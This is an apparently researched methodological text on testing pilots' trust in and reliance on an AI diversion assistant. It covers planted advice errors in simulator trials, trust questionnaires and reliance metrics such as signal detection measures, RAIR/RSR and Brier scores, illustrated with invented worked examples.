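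Testers can also use rehearsals to learn what crews will ask. Both pilots who tried out the Hamburg scenario wanted to know what the airline preferred, so the researchers prepared an answer naming Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf. The answer was realistic, but it gave pilots a reason to choose Hanover that was unrelated to the adviser. A controller or dispatcher in a trial needs a prepared answer to every likely question, and testers should record who asked.

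### How many errors to plant

A trial needs both correct and incorrect advice to measure whether pilots' trust is calibrated. If all the advice is correct, a captain who checks each recommendation carefully can have the same record as one who accepts whatever appears on the screen. A captain who rejects everything would get a perfect score if all the advice were wrong.

Adding more errors gives testers more cases to count, but it also changes what pilots think of the assistant. Suppose it gives bad advice on one diversion in a hundred in service and one in four in the trial. A crew that becomes suspicious during the trial is responding sensibly, and will probably catch a larger share of errors than it would in service. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, had to balance the same two concerns. Each participant received nine correct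 recommendations and three incorrect ones, which would still be an alarming error rate for cockpit equipment. The errors were placed in borderline cases to make them realistic.

Errors can also differ in severity. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) used a simulated AI that suggested the best target five times, a second-rate one twice and the worst one once. Participants got no feedback after each decision, so they could not easily learn how often the AI was wrong. A cockpit trial can withhold feedback this way only if it stops each scenario before the result is clear. A crew that flies on to Salzburg, for example, will soon see the storm.

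Testers could instead let chance decide when the assistant is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) drew a confidence between 50 and 95 per cent for each recommendation, displayed it, and made the advice correct with that probability. An overconfident version lowered the real probability without changing the display, so advice shown at 90 per cent confidence was right only about 77 per cent of the time on average. This method is good for studying whether people use displayed confidence sensibly, but it needs many decisions per person. If an assistant is right nine times in ten and each crew flies five scenarios with one recommendation in each, about 59 per cent of crews will never see a wrong recommendation, so planting errors deliberately is better for a small cockpit trial.

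Placing one error after a long run of good advice most closely resembles normal service, but it takes a lot of simulator time. If each 45-minute scenario contains one recommendation, nine good recommendations and one bad one take seven and a half hours and produce a single observation of how the crew handles bad advice. Shorter scenarios save time but include less ordinary flying. Filling the day with failures also has drawbacks. GAMA warns that repeated demanding failures can tire operational pilots, reduce their confidence, and teach them responses that would be inappropriate in the aircraft they normally fly.

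### Surprise and order

Pilots who enter a simulator generally expect something to go wrong, and people respond differently to a failure they expect. Testers can include flights on which nothing happens, or give the crew a different problem to think about. In the Salzburg case, the passenger's heart attack already does this, because the crew is likely to treat it as the test and the weather as background. Once a crew has discovered one planted error, it will look for more. Testers should therefore report its first encounter separately, because that is the best evidence of how the crew would behave on real flights.

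Zhang and colleagues gave every pilot the scenarios in the same order, starting with a sound recommendation to build initial trust. All the pilots therefore had similar experience of the adviser before the Hanover scenario. However, the researchers could not separate the effect of the Hanover error from the effect of that scenario coming last, just after an unpopular recommendation of Casablanca.

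Trials usually control for order effects by varying the order of the AI's errors between crews. But three kinds of error can be ordered in six ways, and many certification trials have fewer than six crews. A practical compromise is to start every crew with good advice and vary only which kind of error comes first. Even then, each kind would come first for only one or two crews.

### The comparison condition

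To measure over-reliance, testers must also give the same problem to crews without the assistant's recommendation. Suppose six crews in ten follow the assistant's advice to divert to Salzburg. Without the comparison, testers can't tell whether those crews relied too much on the assistant or whether six in ten would have gone there anyway, because Salzburg is nearest and a passenger is dying.

Comparing the assistant with crews' present equipment shows whether they do better with it. To isolate the effect of the advice, a trial can keep the same table of airports and remove only the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues compared a baseline version, which had a basic table, with three versions that offered recommendations, continuous support during normal flight, or both.

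They also assigned each pilot to only one version, a between-subjects design that keeps experience with one version from affecting behaviour with another. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses this design for the same reason, since people adjust their trust after seeing a system perform. However, it requires more pilots. Thirty-two pilots across four versions leaves an average of eight for each, so a few unusually cautious pilots in one group could look like an effect of the version they used.

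In a within-subjects comparison, each crew flies both with and without the assistant, so differences in skill between crews largely cancel out. A crew that has already flown the Salzburg storm will expect it the second time, so the designer needs a second scenario of equal difficulty. Half the crews should fly with the assistant first in case practice helps. This design works well for routine measures such as the time taken to compare airports. For the first response to a hidden error, a between-subjects comparison, in which each crew flies either with or without the assistant, is more reliable, although it needs more crews.

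Certification doesn't necessarily involve either kind of comparison. EASA describes the scenario-based method as a search for differences between what the crew does and what the applicant expected. This can reveal a design problem, but not whether crews would have done better without the assistant.

### Part of a task or a whole flight

A part-task trial presents only the decision or procedure of interest, so researchers can collect more decisions per hour and compare them more easily. A full-mission simulation adds the rest of a flight, including radio calls, checklists and messages from the cabin, so researchers can see whether pilots still check the assistant's weather information when they are busy.

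Zhang and colleagues used an intermediate design. Pilots flew a desktop simulator with a sidestick and other Airbus-style controls, used the adviser on a tablet and announced where they would divert, but did not have to fly there. This let the team collect 96 decisions in sessions of about 90 minutes. Under the same procedure, a crew in the Salzburg case would fail when it announced its choice, even if it would have seen the storm on the radar five minutes later and turned back.

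EASA says that bench tests and static mock-ups should not be used to assess complex cognitive issues, which would include whether a crew recognizes bad advice. For simulations, it recommends realistic air traffic control, pilots wearing headsets, no intervention by observers and no unnecessary interruptions. It accepts differences between the simulator and the final design if the applicant knows what they are and can show that they don't affect the result. For example, a trial of the diversion assistant needs a working weather radar but not an exact copy of the cabin door.

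### A hidden human in place of the AI

If the AI isn't ready, a person can secretly play its part. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. According to *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), the practice goes back at least to a 1971 test of a self-service airline ticket kiosk, and Kelley named it in 1983.

With a hidden person operating the assistant, testers can try one that nobody has built and control the errors it makes. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, had a hidden operator play recorded answers in a robotic voice and in a fixed sequence. Every participant could hear the same thing, but recordings can't answer an unexpected question. *Lessons from Oz* (2019), which studied voice assistants for cars, used a professional actor who had a script but could also improvise.

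In a trial of trust, it is risky to let the hidden operator who plays the assistant improvise. If the captain asks whether Salzburg's weather is current, an operator who knows about the storm may hesitate or give a more helpful answer than the real model would. People also tend to understand half-finished questions that a machine might misread. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reduced such influences by training its hidden operators and not telling them which condition each participant was in. Testers in a cockpit trial could also give the operator only the weather data available to the assistant.

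A scripted display is simpler if the assistant only has to rank airports. Zhang and colleagues used an adjustable scoring formula with weather entered in advance, and needed no machine learning or hidden operator. A working language model, like the one Schlichting and colleagues used, gives the most realistic answers, but testers can't count on it to make a particular mistake at a chosen time.

### What flight trials add

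Pilots in an actual flight face turbulence, noise, changing light and real consequences. EASA considers flight testing the most realistic setting and generally better than a simulator for determining workload. A flight test could show, for example, that pilots can't read the age of a weather report in bright sunlight.

Testers should not send a crew towards a real thunderstorm to find out whether the crew checks the weather. They also can't reproduce the same storm for the next crew or make air traffic control repeat the same calls. According to GAMA, at least one test pilot has to be on board for safety. Crews may take more or fewer risks when they know this. Flight trials are therefore useful for confirming that pilots can operate the assistant under real conditions, but tests involving dangerous errors belong in the simulator.

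### Measures, debriefing and criteria

*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust in AI systems, recorded whether participants accepted, rejected or queried each output. For the Salzburg crew, testers could also note when somebody first looked at the radar or called the controller. EASA wants video recordings, and wants observers to watch for hesitation and unexpected strategies as well as errors. It considers questionnaires alone insufficient because crews aren't always aware of their mistakes.

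Zhang and colleagues asked pilots to think aloud, which helped reveal the reasons for their choices. But a pilot who has to explain a decision may examine it more carefully than usual. This is less of a problem with two pilots, since they normally discuss a diversion anyway.

Testers use the debriefing to learn what observers couldn't see, such as why a crew chose an airport. A crew that flew to Munich may have noticed the old weather report or may simply have disliked the mountains, and only the first is evidence that pilots can catch the assistant's error. EASA recommends neutral, open questions. "How did you choose the airport?" is better than "Why didn't you check the weather?", which implies that the pilots should have checked it. Testers should wait until the last scenario is over to discuss the planted errors and, if a human was playing the AI, to tell participants so.

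For each human error, EASA wants an analysis of its consequences and possible causes, whether anyone detected and recovered from it, and whether the simulator could have affected the result. The applicant then decides whether to change the design, procedures or training, or to do nothing.

The testers should write the criteria before the first crew arrives. EASA expects the assessment plan to include the scenarios and the expected crew behaviour. For Salzburg, the plan could define success as rejecting the airport while the aircraft still has enough fuel to reach Munich comfortably. It should also cover ambiguous cases, such as a crew that turns towards Salzburg and asks for the weather on the way. Otherwise the developer could call this good monitoring while a critic calls it over-reliance.

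The plan should also allow for a second trial, because EASA generally considers a single assessment at the end of development insufficient. If crews miss the storm and the developer makes the age of the weather report more prominent, the same crews can't properly test the change, because they now know to check the report's age. Each repetition needs new pilots, so the developer should not use every available airline crew in the first trial.

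## Questionnaires that ask pilots about trust

Trust is an attitude, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask pilots about it. A questionnaire is cheap, takes a few minutes and gives the developer a number for each pilot. However, researchers have not agreed on which questions to use. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) found about 30 scales, and many researchers had written their own questions, sometimes only one. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) notes that scales also vary widely in how well they have been validated.

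### The 12-item scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used scale in a journal in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team started from words, whereas earlier questionnaires had started from theories of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words had to do with trust, and the team took more words from the students' own descriptions of trust. Another 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. In a third study, participants compared pairs of words for similarity. The team then sorted the words into 12 clusters and wrote a statement for each cluster.

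People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust and seven express trust. The table gives shortened versions, with invented answers from a captain and a first officer who have just flown with the diversion assistant.

| Statement about the system | Type | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is deceptive | Distrust | 2 | 1 |
| 2. It is underhanded | Distrust | 1 | 1 |
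| 3. I am suspicious of it | Distrust | 4 | 2 |
| 4. I am wary of it | Distrust | 6 | 2 |
| 5. Its action will do harm | Distrust | 3 | 2 |
| 6. I am confident in it | Trust | 5 | 4 |
| 7. It provides security | Trust | 4 | 4 |
| 8. It has integrity | Trust | 5 | 4 |
| 9. It is dependable | Trust | 5 | 4 |
| 10. It is reliable | Trust | 5 | 4 |
| 11. I can trust it | Trust | 5 | 4 |
| 12. I am familiar with it | Trust | 6 | 3 |

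To get a single score, testers subtract each distrust answer from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, and then average all 12 answers. The captain's reversed distrust answers add up to 24 and the trust answers to 35, which gives 59 ÷ 12, or 4.9. For the first officer, these totals are 32 and 27, so the score is also 4.9.

When distrust and trust are averaged separately, the captain scores 3.2 for distrust and 5.0 for trust, while the first officer scores 1.6 and 3.9. The captain thinks well of the assistant but is wary of it. The first officer has little suspicion of it but not much confidence in it either. A developer who saw only the total would think the two pilots had the same opinion.

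The last statement is a weak point because participants in the word study rated "familiarity" as unrelated to trust. The team kept it because older questionnaires had used it. If a day of training raises a pilot's answer on familiarity from 2 to 6, the overall score rises by a third of a point, even if the pilot thinks no better of the assistant.

### Whether trust and distrust are opposites

Jian and colleagues concluded that distrust is the opposite of trust. In their study, words that some people linked closely to trust were words that others linked weakly or negatively to distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is good evidence that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings, but weaker evidence about attitudes to a particular system, because a pilot can be both confident in a system and wary of it, like the captain in the example.

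*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the scale on online volunteers who read short descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car. The answers formed two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, as in two earlier analyses by other teams. The statement about being wary fitted both groups about equally well. The split may partly reflect wording, since people often answer negative statements differently from positive ones. Stronger evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes would be an event that changes one but not the other, such as an error that makes pilots warier without making them less confident. Meanwhile, testers lose nothing by reporting separate averages for trust and distrust.

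Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots, also criticise parts of the original analysis as non-standard. They think that the clusters behind the statements match those for trust between people. That could explain why the questionnaire includes a statement about whether the system is underhanded, even when pilots are rating a table of airports. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the scale tends to produce favourable ratings, so an average above the midpoint doesn't by itself show that pilots trust the system.

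### Three alternatives

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, developed the SHAPE Automation Trust Index for air traffic controllers. Körber's questionnaire came from research on automated driving. Researchers who evaluate military systems developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST).

| Scale | What people rate | Whom developers and later researchers tested it on | Pilots |
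|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 statements of trust and distrust | Students, later online volunteers | Not in its development |
| SHAPE Automation Trust Index | Usefulness, reliability, accuracy, understandability, robustness and their own confidence | Air traffic controllers | No |
| Körber | 19 statements, including some on the developers and on similar systems | People judging automated driving | No |
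| TOAST | Nine statements on understanding the system and on its performance | Military-affiliated and civilian groups | No separate pilot group |

The SHAPE index has the closest connection to aviation, and its questions about accuracy and robustness would suit a diversion assistant. But it is meant for air traffic controllers, who work with different equipment and do not ride in the aircraft. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) shows that Körber's statements cover whether the developers are trustworthy and take the user's well-being seriously. A captain who suspects that the airline bought the assistant to save fuel could express that in responding to them.

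TOAST has separate ratings for how well pilots understand a system and how well it performs, which is useful for a learned system. If a pilot claims to understand the assistant's limitations, testers can ask what they are. A pilot who gives a high rating but can't name a limitation such as old weather data understands the assistant less well than the rating suggests.

Scores from different trust scales are not interchangeable. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the Jian scale with one based on Lee and See's theory and concluded that they measure different things. Adapting a scale for the cockpit is also risky. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validation. A developer who drops the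 "underhanded" item because pilots find it ridiculous may get better answers, but should test the shortened version before comparing its scores with published ones.

### General inclination and trust in this system

A review by Hoff and Bashir (2015) divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which culture and age can influence. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the risk and the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system. For example, a first officer might generally trust automation, feel uneasy about it near a thunderstorm, and trust a particular assistant after seeing it do well 20 times.

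Researchers measure the first layer with questions about propensity, such as whether the person tends to trust machines. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, people with a high propensity to trust machines generally gave higher trust ratings, at least to systems that behaved well. A tendency to trust other people predicted ratings much less consistently. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found a similar link in 17 US Army aviators. Those with a higher propensity before the session rated the automation higher on the Jian scale afterwards.

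In a small trial, most of the pilots who readily trust automation can end up in one group by chance. Testers who measure this tendency beforehand can balance the groups or adjust for the difference.

Measuring trust in the assistant before and after the trial shows how flying with it changed that trust. Suppose average trust falls from 5.5 to 4.0 among crews that received the Salzburg advice, and from 5.5 to 5.2 among crews that received only good advice. The error then accounts for roughly 1.2 points of the 1.5-point fall, and the rest may come from ordinary disappointment or fatigue. Researchers can also repeat the propensity questions as a check, because propensity should barely change in a day. If it also drops by a point, pilots may have become harsher about machines in general or may be answering all the questions more cautiously.

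### Trust after an error

Some people expect automation to be almost perfect, a belief that psychologists call the perfect automation schema. They may begin with high trust and lose much of it after one mistake. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire that separates the schema into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the automation made errors, while high expectations made no clear difference. If this holds for pilots, training should not only lower expectations but also teach that the assistant can be poor at judging weather and still be good at comparing runways.

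Tracking such changes requires several ratings per flight, and 12 questions are too many to answer each time. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version, which responded to differences in a system's trustworthiness much as the full scale did. Even three questions can make a crew more wary, as a questionnaire before the flight can. Testers can reduce this problem by asking at the same points on every flight, including flights where nothing goes wrong. The two pilots should answer separately so that the first officer doesn't just agree with the captain.

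Mathematical models can estimate a pilot's trust between ratings. One common type keeps two running totals, *a* for successes and *b* for failures, and estimates trust as *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Suppose a pilot starts with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b* because failures affect trust more than successes do. Trust starts at 0.67 and reaches 0.87 after nine good recommendations. One bad recommendation lowers it to 0.72, and it then takes 20 more good ones to return to 0.87. The weights differ between people, so researchers have to fit them to each pilot's ratings.

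These models only work if the pilot knows whether the advice was good. A crew that rejects the assistant's suggestion of Salzburg and lands in Munich may never find out, so its trust could stay the same even if the assistant was wrong.

The *CRiDiT* testbed updates its estimate of a user's trust from whether the user accepts or rejects the output, which has an effective weight of about 85 per cent, and from the user's ratings, which have about 15 per cent. This may be reasonable for a chatbot that has to react to its user, but the estimate can't be used to test whether trust predicts reliance, because it mostly measures reliance.

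### How well ratings predict reliance

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 published correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or followed its advice. The average correlation was 0.15 (0.13 in her discussion), so differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in behaviour. At that correlation, roughly 55 of every 100 pilots with above-average trust would also rely on the system more than average, compared with 50 if trust and reliance were unrelated.

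The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, so it could easily be due to chance. Several of the 25 correlations also came from the same participants, and some studies left out correlations that were not statistically significant. The exact average is therefore uncertain, but nothing in the collection suggests that a trust rating can replace a measurement of reliance.

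Patton and Wickens (2024) reached the same conclusion in their review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, describing the average correlation between the two across people as quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance when the automation improved. A developer who improves the assistant could therefore see a large gain in trust but only a modest change in how much crews rely on it.

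In a newer study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with an AI's help. Trust and agreement with the AI had a correlation of 0.43 across all participants, but the correlations were negative, between −0.17 and −0.35, within the three groups that used different versions of the explanations. This could happen if the groups differed in their average trust and agreement. The overall correlation would then be poor evidence of whether a more trusting individual follows more advice.

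The evidence from aviators is limited but consistent with this. Ranes and colleagues had their 17 aviators handle four computer tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither their propensity to trust nor the trust they reported after each five-minute trial predicted how much they used the automation. They handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks, and were more likely to accept prompts to use automation when workload was high.

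Seventeen people are too few to rule out a link. In a group of that size, a simple correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.48 to 0.48. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.15 would take around 350 pilots, far more than any simulator trial is likely to recruit.

Trust ratings probably predict reliance only weakly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes a rating, which describes a general impression, from reliance, which happens one decision at a time. A captain may rate trust in the assistant at 5 out of 7 and still reject Salzburg because of the mountains. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust was high and their confidence in their own ability was low, so it is useful to also ask pilots how confident they are that they could choose the airport without help. Finally, if nine crews in ten follow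 the assistant, their behaviour varies little, which leaves little for trust to predict.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a model that included trust scores explained over 70 per cent of the variation in people's intentions to use AI systems, but the volunteers had only read about these systems. They also rated their trust and their intentions minutes apart, on the same kind of seven-point scale. Answers collected this way are much more likely to match each other than to match how someone behaves in a storm.

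### Reading pilots' answers

Pilots have reasons to misstate how much they trust the assistant. They may be reluctant to criticize it if the manufacturer's engineers have been helping them all day or if their airline has already ordered it. Others may understate their trust to appear vigilant. An independent tester can collect the answers under code numbers, which protects the pilots and still lets the tester compare each pilot's answers with what that pilot did.

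Professional caution can also count as distrust on the Jian scale. Airlines train pilots to cross-check equipment that nearly always works, so a captain may rate "I am wary of it" at 6 and mean only that he does his job. The same caution may explain some of the answers in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 220 pilots. About 52 per cent trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, but only 17 per cent would trust an AI agent's decision as much as a human's, and 93 per cent considered it important to be able to override AI and stay informed. Either of the first two figures could be reported as the share of pilots who trust AI. The survey also gave a long-established terrain warning system as an example of simple AI, so some pilots may have been rating equipment they have relied on for years.

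Even an unbiased average is imprecise when it comes from few pilots. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, total scores on the Jian scale, which can run from 12 to 84, still had a standard deviation of about ten points between aviators after the analysis adjusted for propensity to trust. With that much variation and two groups of eight pilots, a difference of up to ten points between the groups could easily be due to chance. Comparing repeated ratings from the same pilots gives a more precise result.

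Ratings are most useful when testers compare them with the crew's behaviour. If a crew rejected Salzburg and both pilots still call the assistant highly reliable, testers should ask about the mismatch in the debriefing. If most pilots rate its accuracy highly but say they don't understand it, the developer knows to work on the explanations. Ratings can also reveal strain that doesn't show in behaviour. Patton points out that operators who must depend on a system they distrust may suffer more stress and spend more time monitoring it. Two crews could follow the same good recommendation and land at the same time, even though one spent the whole descent worrying about the weather report.

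## Measuring whether pilots rely on the right advice

To find out whether pilots rely on an assistant at the right times, testers must look at individual decisions and know which recommendations were right. Suppose ten captains each work through 20 short diversion problems in a simulator. Each problem offers several airports, only one of which is right. Over the 200 problems, the assistant recommends the right airport 160 times and a wrong one 40 times.

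| | Captain accepts | Captain rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Advice is wrong | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the captains accept, which is 22 of 40, or 55 per cent. The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that they reject, which is 8 of 160, or 5 per cent.

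The overall acceptance rate doesn't show how much of the wrong advice the captains accepted. A developer could describe the same results more favourably by reporting that the captains accepted 87 per cent of the advice and that 80 per cent of all the advice was right, which makes their reliance seem to match the assistant's reliability closely. But captains who accept 174 of 200 recommendations could be accepting as few as 14 of the 40 wrong ones or as many as all 40.

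A combined score for "appropriate" decisions has a similar weakness. If most of the advice in a trial is right, anything that makes people more willing to accept it will tend to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

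### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Applied to advice, it assumes that pilots judge how sound each recommendation seems and accept it if that judgment is above some threshold. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice.

Let *H* be the share of right advice that pilots accept and *F* the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.55) is about 0.126 and z(0.95) is about 1.645. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice:

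*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) = 1.645 − 0.126 ≈ 1.52

The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages:

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] ÷ 2 = −(1.645 + 0.126) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.89

A *d′* of 0 would mean the captains accepted right and wrong advice at the same rate. Theirs is well above 0, so they notice some errors. A negative *c* means they lean towards accepting advice.

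Calculating both sensitivity and criterion helps show what a change in training has achieved. Suppose an instructor tells the captains to be more suspicious, and their criterion moves to 0 while their sensitivity stays the same. They would accept about 9 of the 40 wrong recommendations instead of 22, but they would also reject about 36 of the 160 right ones instead of 8. A developer who reported only the fall in over-reliance could claim success, even though the captains had become no better at telling right advice from wrong.

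The calculation assumes that the impressions of right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. It also fails when *H* or *F* is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Analysts often avoid this by adding half a case to the number of acceptances and one case to the total. If every crew receives one right and one wrong recommendation and accepts only the right one, the corrected *d′* is 2.77 for five crews and 3.96 for 20. Most certification trials are small enough that the plain counts are more informative than *d′*.

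Signal detection can also show how far people fall short of using an aid as well as possible. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. Their sensitivity, which here meant how well they told the colours apart rather than good advice from bad, was well short of the statistical ideal. It was closest to the two least efficient of the seven models of collaboration the researchers compared. Choosing an airport is a very different task from judging dots, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a good pilot and a good assistant will perform close to the ideal together.

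### Adding the pilot's own choice

The counts so far don't show what the captains would have chosen without the assistant. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having people decide alone, then decide again after seeing the advice. Suppose the ten captains did this, with the following results.

| Advice | Captain's first choice | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
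|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 118 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a pilot who was wrong at first switches to right advice:

RAIR = 34 ÷ 40 = 85 per cent

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a pilot who was right at first keeps that choice against wrong advice:

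RSR = 15 ÷ 30 = 50 per cent

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. In the example, RAIR and RSR together use only 70 of the 200 cases. They miss the two cases in which a captain abandoned a right choice that the assistant had supported, and three in which a captain rejected wrong advice but chose a different wrong airport. Those three cases are why the captains rejected wrong advice 18 times but chose well only 15 times.

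With the assistant, the captains are right in 167 of the 200 cases, compared with 150 on their own. The assistant alone is right in 160. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a combined result better than either the person or the AI achieves alone, so these captains would meet the definition. But in the 40 cases with wrong advice, the captains' right choices fall from 30 to 15. The overall result doesn't show this drop because they gain 32 right choices in the 160 cases with right advice.

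Captains could also achieve part of the overall gain without using any judgement. If they accepted all the advice, they would be right 160 times, ten more than on their own. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a related point about explanations, calling it arguably naive to think people exercise meaningful oversight when explanations merely induce blind trust.

Including cases where the pilot and the assistant initially agreed can also make pilots look better at judging advice than they are. If testers count only the 70 disagreements in which the captain or the assistant was right, the captains accept right advice 85 per cent of the time and wrong advice 50 per cent of the time. Their *d′* falls from 1.52 to 1.04, and their under-reliance rate rises from 5 to 15 per cent. *Adjust for Trust* counts only disagreements, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those of a trial that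 counts every recommendation.

Reading RAIR or RSR alone can be misleading. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong for half the reviews. When the advice came without explanations, RAIR was about 30 per cent and RSR about 72 per cent. People therefore switched to wrong advice about 28 per cent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They seem mostly to have kept their first answers whatever the AI recommended, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

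Highlighting the words behind the AI's judgement raised RAIR to 39 per cent, while RSR barely changed at 69 per cent. This is some evidence that highlighting helped participants tell right advice from wrong, though the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant. Participants were right only about 55 per cent of the time on their own, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so many of the right answers they kept were probably lucky. RSR should be more informative with pilots, who usually have a reason for their first choice.

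Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies and found that ten compared final decisions with the quality of the advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a framework called technology dominance. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), that framework uses odds ratios to express how strongly an AI changes final decisions for better or worse. Testers can make their results comparable with most other studies by publishing all eight counts in the last two columns of the table and the number of recommendations accepted.

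### How asking first changes behaviour

Twenty of the 22 studies in that review asked people to make a decision before they saw the advice. On a real flight, a captain may open the assistant's display before forming any opinion, so the procedure adds a step that most flights wouldn't include.

Asking for a first choice could make captains more careful, so they may catch errors in the trial that they would miss in service. It works much like cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer and which the same review lists among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. Asking could also make captains stubborn. A captain who has just told an observer "Munich" may be reluctant to change to Salzburg even when Salzburg is right, which would lower RAIR and raise RSR.

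There is limited evidence on how much it matters whether people make their own judgement before seeing an AI's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the case, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. However, one group could still have accepted more wrong advice if it also accepted more right advice.

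A comparison group that never sees the advice avoids the problem. If that group chooses correctly in 75 per cent of the cases where the advice is wrong, and captains who see the advice straight away do so in only 37.5 per cent, the advice has halved the success rate, and nobody had to state a first choice. Testers cannot calculate RAIR and RSR with this design, because both require two choices from the same pilot. They could also ask only half of the assisted captains to choose first and compare how often each half accepts wrong advice. In a full simulation with two pilots, the cockpit recording may show which airport the crew had in mind before anyone opened the display.

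### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust ratings on a seven-point scale can't be compared directly with an assistant's reliability, because a 5 doesn't correspond to any percentage. Testers can instead ask, before each decision, how likely the pilot thinks the advice is to be right. A simple measure of calibration is then:

calibration error = average estimate − share of advice that was right

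In the example, a captain who says 80 per cent every time has a calibration error of zero, but can't tell one recommendation from another and so lacks what Lee and See call resolution. A second captain says 90 per cent for 160 recommendations, of which 144 are right, and 40 per cent for the other 40, of which 16 are right. This captain's average is also 80 per cent, so the calibration error is again zero.

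The Brier score, which forecasters use, distinguishes the two captains. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the captain's estimate of the probability that the advice is right, and *o* is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. The captain who always says 80 per cent scores 0.16, and the captain who can tell good cases from doubtful ones scores 0.12.

Another way to measure resolution is to divide the change in a pilot's estimates by the change in the assistant's actual reliability. If reliability rises from 60 to 90 per cent between two regions and the pilot's estimate rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the result is 10 ÷ 30, or about a third. A pilot whose estimate rose by the full 30 points would score 1.

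To measure specificity, testers need separate estimates for each part of the system, such as the weather data and the runway data, and repeated estimates as the weather report gets older.

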